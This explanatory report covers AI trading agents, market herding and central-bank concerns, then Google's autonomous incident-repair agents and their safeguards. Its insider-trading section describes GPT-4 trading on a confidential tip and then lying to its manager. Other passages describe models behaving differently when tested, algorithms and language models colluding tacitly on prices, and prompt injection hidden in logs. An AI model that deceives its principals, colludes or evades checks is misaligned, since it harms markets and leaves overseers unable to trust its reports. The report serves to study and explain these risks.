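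Robinhood charges no commission on shares and instead receives payments from the trading firms it sends customers' orders to. Those firms profit partly from the gap between buying and selling prices, and earn the most when a customer's order does not signal that the price is about to move. Agents that react quickly to news could therefore earn Robinhood less per order, as The Information points out, while agents with predictable strategies could earn it more. Either way, Robinhood could gain from more trading overall even if its customers did not.

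Critics have mostly questioned whether people should trust agents with money and whether anyone is supervising them. Axios contrasted letting AI write an e-mail with letting it handle one's finances. In June a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to ask the SEC chair how agentic trading is overseen, and requested an answer by 31 July. FINRA had already named agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk. Roberts adds that many agents could buy or sell the same asset at the same time. Robinhood's free offer may increase that risk by steering many customers towards a single model.

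### Other brokers

Webull, another US brokerage, also lets customers connect their own agents. According to Finder, it offers the service to all its US clients and already lets agents trade futures and event contracts. Agents can trade more kinds of assets there than at Robinhood, including leveraged ones.

SoFi takes a more restrictive approach with a tool called Composer, which carries out fixed strategies that the customer has reviewed before any money is at stake. This is less flexible than using a language model. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the companies that accept outside agents through MCP, although Finder describes Public as keeping its AI inside its own app.

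## What central banks and regulators fear from trading agents

Central banks worry more about many agents making the same trade than about one agent losing its owner's money. They argue that agents that share a model and read the same data react alike, and faster than people can intervene. The agents' combined orders move the price, which prompts more orders in the same direction. There is some evidence for each step, but much of it comes from older kinds of automation or from simulations.

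### Why a slight tendency to agree matters

Suppose 100,000 agents each place one order, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. The orders average zero, with a standard deviation of $1,000. If the agents decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of $1,000 × √100,000, or about $0.3 million.

If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes $1,000 × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)), where N is the number of agents. At a correlation of 0.1, that is about $32 million, a hundred times the figure for uncorrelated agents.

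| Correlation between any two agents | Total flow, 100,000 agents | Total flow, 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 million | $1 million |
| 0.001 | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $32 million | $316 million |

With independent agents, a tenfold increase in numbers raises the typical imbalance only about threefold. With correlated agents it raises the imbalance almost tenfold.

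A correlation of 0.1 would also be easy to miss. If the orders follow a normal distribution, two agents picked at random would trade in the same direction about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if their orders were uncorrelated. The agents would place about $80 million of orders in all, so they would still sell about $24 million even if their net purchases were $32 million. Seeing agents on both sides of a market, as in DX Terminal Pro, is therefore weak evidence that their orders balance.

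It is unclear how strong the correlation would be in a real market. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in November that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A flaw in a shared model, or false information planted where many agents would read it, could then affect all of them. The rush for a single token in DX Terminal Pro fits this account, although those agents shared a prompt template as well as a model.

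However, agents that share a model don't always make the same trades. In DXRG's replay test, the Qwen models usually made a different choice when they faced the same situation again. An owner would consider this inconsistency a fault, but it probably makes a crowd of agents safer. More reliable models could increase the correlation between agents' trades.

By contrast, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports less herding when language models took the place of people in classic laboratory experiments. The models relied more on private information and less on what other traders did, though they could still be led to follow the crowd when told to maximise profit. The result eases concern about imitation more than about correlation, because agents that ignore one another can still make the same trade if they have all read the same headline.

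Correlated trading also happens without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets. Market intelligence suggests that their efforts to reduce this borrowing helped push up French bond yields this year. Agents should therefore be compared with the people and programs they replace, which also copy one another and read the same news.

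### From orders to falling prices

Most language-model agents are slow by market standards. DX Terminal Pro's agents acted about every five minutes, while specialist trading firms' programs react in well under a thousandth of a second. But five minutes is little time for a person to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do, as Knight Capital's staff found. Running agents on different schedules helps a little by spreading out their orders, but agents that wait for a price to cross some threshold would all act at once.

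How much trading agents' orders move prices depends on the market. By a common rule of thumb, an order moves the price by roughly the asset's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. For a share that trades $1 billion a day and has a daily volatility of 2 per cent, a net order of $32 million would move the price by about 0.36 per cent. For a small company's share that trades $50 million a day and has a daily volatility of 4 per cent, the same order would move it by about 3.2 per cent. So the worry is more immediate for small companies' shares and obscure cryptocurrencies than for the largest markets.

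A fall in price becomes dangerous if it triggers more selling. Suppose each fall of 1 per cent prompts sell orders that cause a further fall of f per cent. The total fall is then 1/(1 − f) times the first one, or twice as large if f is 0.5 and ten times as large if f is 0.9. If f reaches 1, the fall continues until something else stops it, such as new buyers or a trading halt.

Leverage raises f because liquidations add to the selling. On 10 October 2025, after the US president threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Fixed liquidation rules were enough to produce that cascade. Agents like those in the DXAP fleet, which kept the same leverage in calm and volatile markets, would add to the positions at risk in the next cascade.

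### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known precedent lasted only minutes. The official US account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

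High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them again. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which the investor's program used as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so the program sold faster. But much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

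The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling as firms withdrew from the market. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less.

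The causes remain disputed. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the investor's orders made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while they were being carried out. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern when prices fell, which suggests that they made the fall worse without starting it. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with misleading others about demand that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The official account, published five years before the charges, did not mention him.

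Whichever cause mattered most, the crash supports the steps about speed, price impact and feedback. It gives little support to the claim about shared models, since the selling program and the high-frequency traders' programs had different designs and goals. A market of varied agents could therefore also produce a spiral.

Robinhood's agentic accounts held just over $250 million in total in late October, about a sixteenth of what that one investor set out to sell.

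### The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve

In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). Agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could then amplify volatility during market stress, especially if their goals drift from the ones they were given. She described attacks on computer systems as a more immediate concern than trading.

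In the speech, Breeden presented three possible remedies as subjects for research: making markets resilient enough to cope with agents, building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and adding guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These guardrails would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. It had already told Parliament in April that it was running such tests, and rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

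Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that finance needs rules specific to AI, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. This goes somewhat further than the speech, in which Breeden said that better governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". Breeden did say that it was unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes.

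Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has raised similar concerns for longer. In May 2024 he warned that "deep trading agents", which act partly on their own and which traders may not fully understand, could collude undetected or amplify shocks, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported. He said heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was again warning of collusion, volatility and a threat to liquidity provision, the steady supply of offers to buy and sell that lets others trade, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. These statements are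 compatible because the October 2025 one described the risk at the time and the others described what could happen.

The full committee discussed the subject on 26 November. It examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England wrote in its own summary that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. It linked this mainly to cyber and operational risks, and to finance's growing dependence on the same few technology providers.

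Barr had spoken in Milan ten days earlier, in what he said was his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year (*Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He warned of herding, and of self-learning algorithms that could manipulate or destabilise markets, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He had also warned of herding in February 2025. But he said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, EconoTimes reported. He said he wanted to guard against these dangers, and neither news report mentions a proposal for a market-wide kill switch.

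A few days before the speech, the Federal Reserve published a survey in which 87 per cent of its contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters lists their main worries as cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure is a poor guide to concern about trading agents.

Barr also feared that customers' agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits at the first sign of trouble. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make this unlikely any time soon. The authorisation problem Barr described is already happening, as major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable signs that the customers had authorised them.

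### Would a market-wide stop work?

US markets already have safeguards that apply to both human and automated trading, and regulators tightened them after 2010. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now normally halts share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. These halts took effect on four days in March 2020. Separate limits prevent trades in a single share at prices too far from its recent average, and brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange.

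These protections respond to prices and orders, so nobody has to work out whether an AI model is responsible. A kill switch for agents alone would be harder to build, because an exchange often can't tell whether a person, a script or a language model chose the order a broker sends it. Brokers could label the orders, which should be easy at Robinhood because agents trade in separate accounts. But stopping every agent would also stop those buying during a fall or trying to reduce their risk.

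Trading halts can make a sell-off worse if traders expect them. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, and it ended trading early on two of its first four days. Regulators then suspended it amid criticism that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. Limits on each agent's leverage and order size seem a better first step, because they would act earlier and give nobody a reason to rush. Market-wide halts could then be kept for disruptions that those limits fail to prevent.

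Neither protection covers every market where agents trade. Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock and have no trading halt that applies across all of them. The agents with the most autonomy and the highest leverage have traded on these exchanges.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

Owners give their agents different instructions, which should reduce the correlation. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) told language models in a simulated share market to act as, for instance, value investors, momentum traders or market makers, who offer to both buy and sell. The models kept to their assigned strategies, so a value investor would tend to buy what a momentum trader was selling. The effect would be weaker if most owners gave similar instructions, such as to buy whenever a popular share falls, though those orders would still slow a fall.

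Agents could also make markets more liquid. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) examined a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange that made automated trading easier, and found that it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. This is good evidence about ordinary days but weaker evidence about crises. In 2010 many automated firms withdrew when other traders most needed them, which is why Hall's point about liquidity matters.

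There appears to be no public evidence that language-model agents have disrupted a major market. The nearest case is the herding in DX Terminal Pro, which took place in a small market open only to agents. This is only mildly reassuring, because few agents traded with much money until recently and because tracing a cause takes time. The official account of the flash crash took almost five months, and the charges against Sarao took five years.

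### Collusion without an agreement

Agents could also harm a market while it looks calm. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders who know something about an asset's true value. Large orders reveal that knowledge and move the price, which leaves less profit for everyone. The traders would earn more together if they all held back, but each would still be tempted to trade more than the others.

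Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated these traders with reinforcement-learning algorithms. The algorithms could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. This happened in two ways.

When others did little random trading, prices showed whether an algorithm had traded too aggressively. The algorithms learned to respond to such a price by trading aggressively themselves for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. Human cartels enforce their agreements in much the same way.

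When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this to work, but the algorithms still traded cautiously. An aggressive order sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the algorithm then rated aggressive trading as poor and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the rating. It did correct ratings that were too high, because it kept using those strategies. All the algorithms had this bias, so they all became too cautious, and each profited from the others' caution.

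Competition law usually depends on proving an agreement, and here there is none. The second mechanism doesn't even involve a strategy for punishing rivals. Its profits depend on the algorithms making the same error, so shared designs are a concern even apart from the risk of crashes.

These simple algorithms learned over very long simulations in an unchanging market, so the results may not carry over to real trading. Language models, however, don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models setting prices for competing sellers quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the prompt substantially changed how high the prices went. That experiment involved the sale of goods, so neither study shows that language-model agents collude in financial markets.

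### The insider-trading test

Collusion of this kind breaks no instruction. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined whether a model would knowingly break a rule. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) made GPT-4 a trader at an imaginary firm. The firm was doing badly, and a manager demanded better results. The manager had also made clear that trading on inside information was forbidden. GPT-4 then received a tip about an unannounced merger.

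GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs. It then usually gave its manager another reason for the trade and, when asked directly, usually denied having known about the merger. Reducing the pressure made this behaviour less common, as did stronger warnings against illegal trading, though the warnings did not eliminate it. The researchers built the situation to tempt the model, so the rate does not estimate how often a real trading agent would break the law. The test showed that a model could trade illegally and lie about it without anyone telling it to deceive.

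GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later work suggests that training can help a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained the o3 model to reason about written rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 kinds of test, the share of responses with such covert behaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the trained model recognising more often that it was being tested. Breeden's speech also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

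Unlike these researchers, a brokerage can restrict what the model sees. An agent that never receives confidential information can't trade on it. Banks have long kept staff who advise on mergers apart from staff who trade, and the same separation would protect against an agent whose honesty is uncertain.

### FINRA's position

FINRA has so far relied on its existing rules. It intends them to be neutral about technology, so a firm's duties to supervise its business, keep records and treat customers fairly still apply when it uses AI. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the risks it associates with agents:

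- An agent may act without a person validating or approving its actions.
- It may go beyond the scope and authority that its user intended.
- Its reasoning may run through so many steps that the firm can't trace or explain the result.
- It may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data.
- A general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge that a task requires.
- A badly designed reward may lead it to choose actions that harm investors, firms or markets.

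FINRA suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, deciding where a person must be involved, recording agents' actions and limiting what agents can do. Most of these measures address a single firm and its own agents. Correlated trading could arise even if every firm followed the advice, because no firm can see what other firms' agents are about to do.

Existing rules also fit some kinds of agent better than others. If a brokerage's own agent places manipulative orders, the firm is an obvious party to hold responsible. If a customer connects an outside agent, FINRA has authority over the broker, but not over the customer or the company that made the model. The broker must still watch for manipulation in the orders it handles. Robinhood's terms disclaim any supervision of customers' agents. They do not remove that duty, but they leave it unclear how much the broker has to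 know about the agent behind an order.

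## Google's agents for repairing live services

Google builds the agents that repair its live services, the tools they use and the systems they change, so it can place checks at every step. A broker, by contrast, may know very little about the agent behind a customer's order. Papapanagiotou and colleagues described Google's agents in May 2026. One of the agents, AI Operator, now resolves some minor incidents without human approval.

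Google wants agents to do this work partly because AI is speeding up software development. It aims to make up to four times as many code changes while holding the cost of running its services steady. If incidents grew in proportion, its engineers could have up to four times as many to handle. But Google does not plan to use agents everywhere. Conventional automation that already works can stay, according to the blog post accompanying the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

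### Five levels of autonomy

Google describes its progress towards autonomous repair in five levels.

| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors the service | Investigate, choose a fix and carry it out |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests causes | Choose a fix and carry it out |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also carries out the fix | Approve each plan beforehand |
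| L3, high autonomy | Also approves the fix, in well-defined cases | Handle unfamiliar incidents and those that need several steps |
| L4, full autonomy | Plans a series of steps and adjusts it until the service is stable | Nothing during the incident |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L0 as entirely human-driven, but their own table counts monitoring as automated even there.

Google requires more evidence for moves to levels where a mistake could do more harm. Moving to L1 mostly requires that the tools exist and engineers use them, since a bad suggestion does no direct damage. For L2, engineers must be confident that the system reliably proposes the right action, and the system needs a safe way to act. For L3, the critical step, an agent must show a sustained and statistically significant success rate on past incidents whose correct fixes human experts have verified. For L4, it must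 also manage complicated incidents from beginning to end.

Google has not published the success rates it requires. An agent would need about 300 correct results in a row to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Google grants L3 only for specific scenarios, so each scenario probably needs its own record, and rare kinds of incident may never provide enough cases.

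### From alert to repair

Suppose a new version of a service starts returning errors in one cell, Google's term for a group of machines. Monitoring software raises an alert, and Google's AI Alert system intercepts it before it reaches the engineer on call. Its agents simultaneously search measurements, logs, records of recent changes and maps of how services depend on one another. They have about two minutes, because the outage continues while they work. They might find that the errors began just after the new version was deployed, and that a similar incident happened last month.

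AI Alert adds these findings to the alert, with links to the data so the engineer can check them. It can read data but cannot change anything. Swapnil Haria, a Google software engineer, explained in an earlier Google podcast episode, *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, that an engineer typically takes three or four minutes to get to a desk. The findings can therefore be ready when the engineer arrives.

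Once someone declares an incident, another system retrieves relevant material, including playbooks and records of similar incidents, and adds it to the model's prompt. The system then writes a hypothesis that gives the engineer one credible lead and some ways to check it. In this example the lead would be the new version, and the engineer could check whether cells still running the old one are healthy.

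Engineers can also open an Investigation Dashboard, a page of evidence that software assembles for that incident. It draws on more than a hundred "troubleshooters", programs that product teams wrote to check their own services for symptoms. The simplest analysis flags unusual patterns in charts. More advanced analysis connects those patterns to the alert, selects the ones worth investigating and, ideally, identifies the cause.

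AI Operator can respond to the alert before an engineer does. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and can start more agents to examine something in more depth. Engineers can follow its reasoning on a shared screen and redirect it at any step. Google keeps the text in each step to a minimum because a model can lose track or start making things up during a long investigation.

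After identifying a cause, AI Operator chooses a mitigation, which here would be a rollback to the previous version. The usual order is to mitigate first and analyze the cause afterward. Analyzing first makes sense if it takes only a minute or two, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how long AI Operator needs.

AI Operator cannot carry out the rollback itself. It sends a request to a separate service, Actus, which turns the request into a precise plan. Actus then does a dry run to predict the plan's effects without changing anything. It also confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress that could conflict with it. If the plan passes and AI Operator has permission to act alone, Actus carries it out, then keeps checking whether the rollback has succeeded.

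A rollback can succeed without fixing the service, so if the alert doesn't clear within a set period, AI Operator investigates again and looks for another mitigation. If it can't find the cause or the situation is outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts its full investigation in Google's incident system.

Google's Detectr system looks for outages in customers' complaints. It can catch faults that never raise an alert, but only after customers have noticed them and complained. It collects support requests and posts from social media and product forums, discards the irrelevant ones and groups the rest by likely outage. After removing groups that look like noise, it writes a report that can go to the responsible team. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use it, and Google credits it with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

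### Why a separate service carries out the action

A model may respond differently when the same situation recurs, and a new version may behave differently again. Because Actus is separate, Google can change the model in AI Operator without changing the checks on its actions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sometimes call Actus an agent too (the Actuation Agent or Mitigation Safety Verification Agent), but they describe its safety checks as deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same conditions gets the same answer.

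Draining a cell, which means sending its traffic elsewhere, will spread an outage to the remaining cells if they don't have enough spare capacity. Ramón Medrano Llamas, a Google reliability engineer, described an extreme case on Google's podcast, in which an agent decides to drain every data centre at once. Actus checks the available capacity and limits the rate of such actions across Google's systems, whereas Knight Capital had no comparable check on the orders leaving its router. Actus applies the same rules to requests from people.

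The separation also gives some protection against prompt injection. An attacker who hid an instruction in a log might get AI Operator to request a harmful action, but the request would still have to pass Actus's checks.

Actus is better suited to stopping dangerous actions than useless ones. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk, Palcuie describes a misdiagnosis at Anthropic that could get past checks like Actus's. Claude's servers cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. When they lose the cache, they have to redo the work, and the graph of requests roughly doubles. Each time Palcuie asked Claude about such a graph, it blamed a rise in demand and recommended more servers, despite six or seven corrections. A note in its instructions helped with this fault, but Claude still confused correlation with cause in other cases.

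A request for more servers could easily pass every check that Actus makes, because an incident is open and adding capacity is usually safe. The outage would continue until someone identified the lost cache.

### Safeguards and the failures they address

Google gives each agent an identity separate from any person's. An agent that used an engineer's login would have all of that engineer's access, and one bad prompt could then bring down services worldwide. According to Amazon, overly broad permissions contributed to an outage of its Cost Explorer. Separate identities also let investigators tell whether a person or an agent made a change.

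A separate identity helps little if the agent still has access to everything. Google therefore gives each agent only the permissions its task requires, and only when it needs them, a practice known as the principle of least privilege. If an agent investigating slow searches mistakenly tries to delete a database, the command fails because the agent lacks permission.

Dry runs address a different mistake, in which the agent has the right permission but misjudges how much its action will affect. A command intended for one machine might match a thousand, and a dry run would reveal this before anything changed. A dry run is less likely to reveal everything that a rollback would undo. If developers have made dozens of changes since the last good version, going back to it may also remove security fixes. Google expects this problem to grow as AI speeds up releases, so it wants to rely more on switching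 off individual features or quickly fixing the faulty code.

An agent can also get stuck restarting the same server because each restart fails to clear the alert. Rate limits cap how often it can act, and automatic circuit breakers stop it if it gets out of control or uses too many resources. These controls do little against a single large mistake, so they can't replace the checks on each plan.

The right level of approval depends on the circumstances. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that a rollback may be safe in general but unsafe while a service is receiving new settings. Draining a cell is also riskier at a region's busiest time. Google's risk assessment considers the time of day, other incidents, current releases and how much of its error budget (the amount of failure its team has agreed to tolerate) a service has left. If the risk is too high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus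 automatically downgrades a request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it, though this works only if the assessment recognises the danger.

In the worst outages, engineers can use an emergency stop, which Google calls the Red Button, to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents. It is meant to keep agents from making a complex outage worse while people are trying to understand it. However, pausing an action halfway can leave a system partly changed, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how Actus deals with that.

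### What the agents may do without approval

As of May 2026, AI Operator needed an engineer's approval for critical operations (L2) but could act without approval in minor incidents (L3). Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not define a minor incident but hope to automate routine ones, such as local capacity shortages and familiar, temporary task failures. The summary of a Google talk in DevOpsDays' *Agents in Action* gives similar examples, including stuck software releases and noisy, low-impact tickets.

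Google does not describe any agent as operating at L4, but AI Operator can already look for a second mitigation when its first one fails, which is part of Google's definition of L4.

Google appears to have only recently let its agents act alone. Haria had told Google's podcast that agents needed human permission to change live systems. In January 2026, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas still said that a person confirmed every change, though they expected this to end as confidence in the agents grew.

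Matt Zelesko, who leads Google's reliability engineers, also described a more cautious approach than the May paper. In Google's podcast *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, apparently recorded in spring 2026, he encouraged broad use of AI for investigation but wanted a person involved whenever a mitigation changed a live system. He said Google allowed agents only a fairly limited set of actions on live systems. Google may have widened their authority soon afterwards, or Zelesko may have described the general rule without mentioning the exceptions for minor incidents.

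Approval at L2 is a weaker safeguard if engineers stop examining the proposals. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect growing volumes of code to turn line-by-line review into rubber-stamping, and the same could happen with mitigations. Bainbridge (1983) identified a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, the person cannot check that decision in real time and can judge only whether it seems acceptable. Google's visible reasoning and fixed checks make that judgement easier, but an engineer in a hurry may still approve a plausible mistake.

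### What Google's figures measure

Google measures its progress mainly by mean time to mitigation, the average time it takes to stop an incident's harm. It evaluated the AI-written hypotheses in an A/B test, which compares cases with and without a change and normally assigns them at random. Engineers given the hypotheses stopped the harm 10 per cent faster, which would cut a 60-minute average to 54. This is the strongest of Google's figures because random assignment rules out many other explanations, although Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give the number of incidents or a margin of error. People still chose the mitigation, so the test measured the benefit of better information.

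Investigation Dashboards reduced the average time by about 44 per cent, but only for "supported incidents", presumably those for which teams had written suitable troubleshooters. Teams may well have started with the faults they understood best, so the figure does not show that the dashboards would help as much with unfamiliar ones. It is also weaker evidence of the dashboards' effect because Google does not attribute it to an A/B test.

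Automated anomaly detection also increased the dashboards' findings by 195 per cent, though the extra findings help only if they are relevant. Several commercial products offer similar help with diagnosis.

AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but that total does not show how many it resolved, how many it passed to engineers or how often it acted without approval.

Google gives no rate of wrong actions for any of these systems, and a shorter average outage can hide serious errors. If an agent shortened 99 outages by five minutes each and lengthened one by five hours, the average outage would still be about two minutes shorter. Google stores a record of every AI Operator run, so it could probably calculate how often engineers rejected its proposals and how often an unapproved action made an incident worse. Those figures would be much better evidence for widening its authority than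 average outage times.

### How past incidents grade the agent

To test an agent on past incidents, Google needs to know which action fixed each one. Haria estimated on Google's podcast that nobody had recorded this for 99 per cent of incidents. The data an agent would need to investigate an incident also disappeared, sometimes after 20 or 30 days. Haria's team switched from "escalate" to "delegate" as its term for passing a problem to another service's engineers, because Google's incident system used "escalate" for something else and some people took it to mean raising the severity.

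Google now collects much of this information as incidents happen. Its IRM-Analyzer system reads chat messages, notes and commands, and reconstructs what the responders did and in what order. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests which actions fixed it. The engineer can accept, change or reject each suggestion, which takes much less effort than filling in a spreadsheet later.

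Google grades the resulting answers as Bronze, Silver or Gold. Software produces the Bronze answers using rules of thumb, while human experts verify the Gold ones. Silver answers also come from software, but Google estimates their reliability by comparing them with Gold answers and requires them to meet a minimum quality. The experts regularly check a sample drawn from different kinds of incident, so that the most common kinds do not dominate.

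Errors in the reference answers can make an agent's score too low or too high. If an agent is right 95 per cent of the time but 10 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, it will score only about 86 per cent, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. If the agent and the labelling software tend to make the same mistakes, the score will be too high. Even Gold answers carry some of this risk, because a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion that looks right.

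Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing collection of recent incidents. Another language model grades each agent's reasoning and choice of tools, while ordinary code compares its final mitigation with the Gold answer. The results include precision, the share of proposed mitigations that are correct, and recall, the share of correct mitigations that the agent finds. An agent that passes every doubtful case to a person will have high precision and low recall, which is much safer than the reverse when agents act without approval.

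Papapanagiotou and colleagues give one example of a failure, in which AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident and did not mitigate it. The grading model wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. This is a quick way to learn from mistakes, but an agent may lose marks for a mitigation that would have worked as well as the engineer's. Recent incidents will also include few rare disasters, so good results are weak evidence of how an agent would handle one.

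AI-written records could make the tests less reliable over time. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe an agent that drafts postmortems, the reports engineers write after incidents, and want to feed these reports back into Gemini. Palcuie found that Claude wrote readable postmortems but tended to settle on one cause when there had been several. Palcuie warned that unreviewed drafts can spread false accounts through a company. Claude now adds a note wherever it is uncertain, and Palcuie's team does not treat a postmortem as official until people have resolved every note. The notes do not help with errors that Claude makes confidently.

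### Should engineers keep their manual skills?

As agents handle more incidents, engineers will get less practice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues accept this and argue that it is "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the workload. They want engineers to design safety limits, curate the Gold answers and oversee the agents. Zelesko said on Google's podcast that engineers should still understand the infrastructure, though at a more general level, and suggested that AI could help teach them.

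But AI Operator hands engineers the incidents it cannot solve, which are likely to be the hardest. Suppose an engineer used to handle 50 incidents a year and agents now resolve 40 of them. The engineer now gets a fifth as much practice, and little of it comes from simple incidents where a mistake would do limited harm.

Bainbridge described the same problem more than forty years ago. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget what they don't use. Yet taking over from a failing automatic system requires an up-to-date picture of the process and more skill than usual, because something abnormal is happening. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build that picture. AI Operator's written history should help an engineer catch up more quickly, but it could also mislead them if the agent has been pursuing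 the wrong cause.

The effect may take years to appear. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the time, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. Google's current engineers are in a similar position to those operators, since many learned by handling the kinds of incidents that agents may soon resolve.

Palcuie has the same worry about software engineers. Someone who approves a rollback Claude suggested may learn little when it works. Junior engineers who don't get to handle easy incidents may be badly prepared for a major one. Experienced engineers may lose a reason to fix underlying faults, because those faults no longer wake them at night.

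Haria also warned on Google's podcast against agents that handle outages without engineers ever learning about them. Bainbridge observed that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. An agent that restarts a server every night because its memory keeps filling up could hide the underlying fault in the same way.

Google's argument is strongest for routine commands. Engineers have little need to practise typing a rollback that software performs reliably, and prolonging an outage to give them practice would be hard to justify. The argument is much weaker for diagnosis, because Google's safeguards rely on people who can do it. Actus sends risky requests to engineers for approval, and the Red Button returns the work to them during the most complex outages. Human experts also decide whether the Gold answers are correct, so a decline in their skill would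 weaken the tests that agents must pass. The Google design principles described in the post accompanying the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues call for automated or manual backups for its agents, and a manual backup works only if someone still knows how to use it.

Engineers can practise without waiting for real outages. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. She also argued that the most successful automation may require the most training, because people rarely intervene. USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026) includes a workshop on practising incident response in staged exercises. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so this training needs to teach general methods of investigation as well as specific responses.

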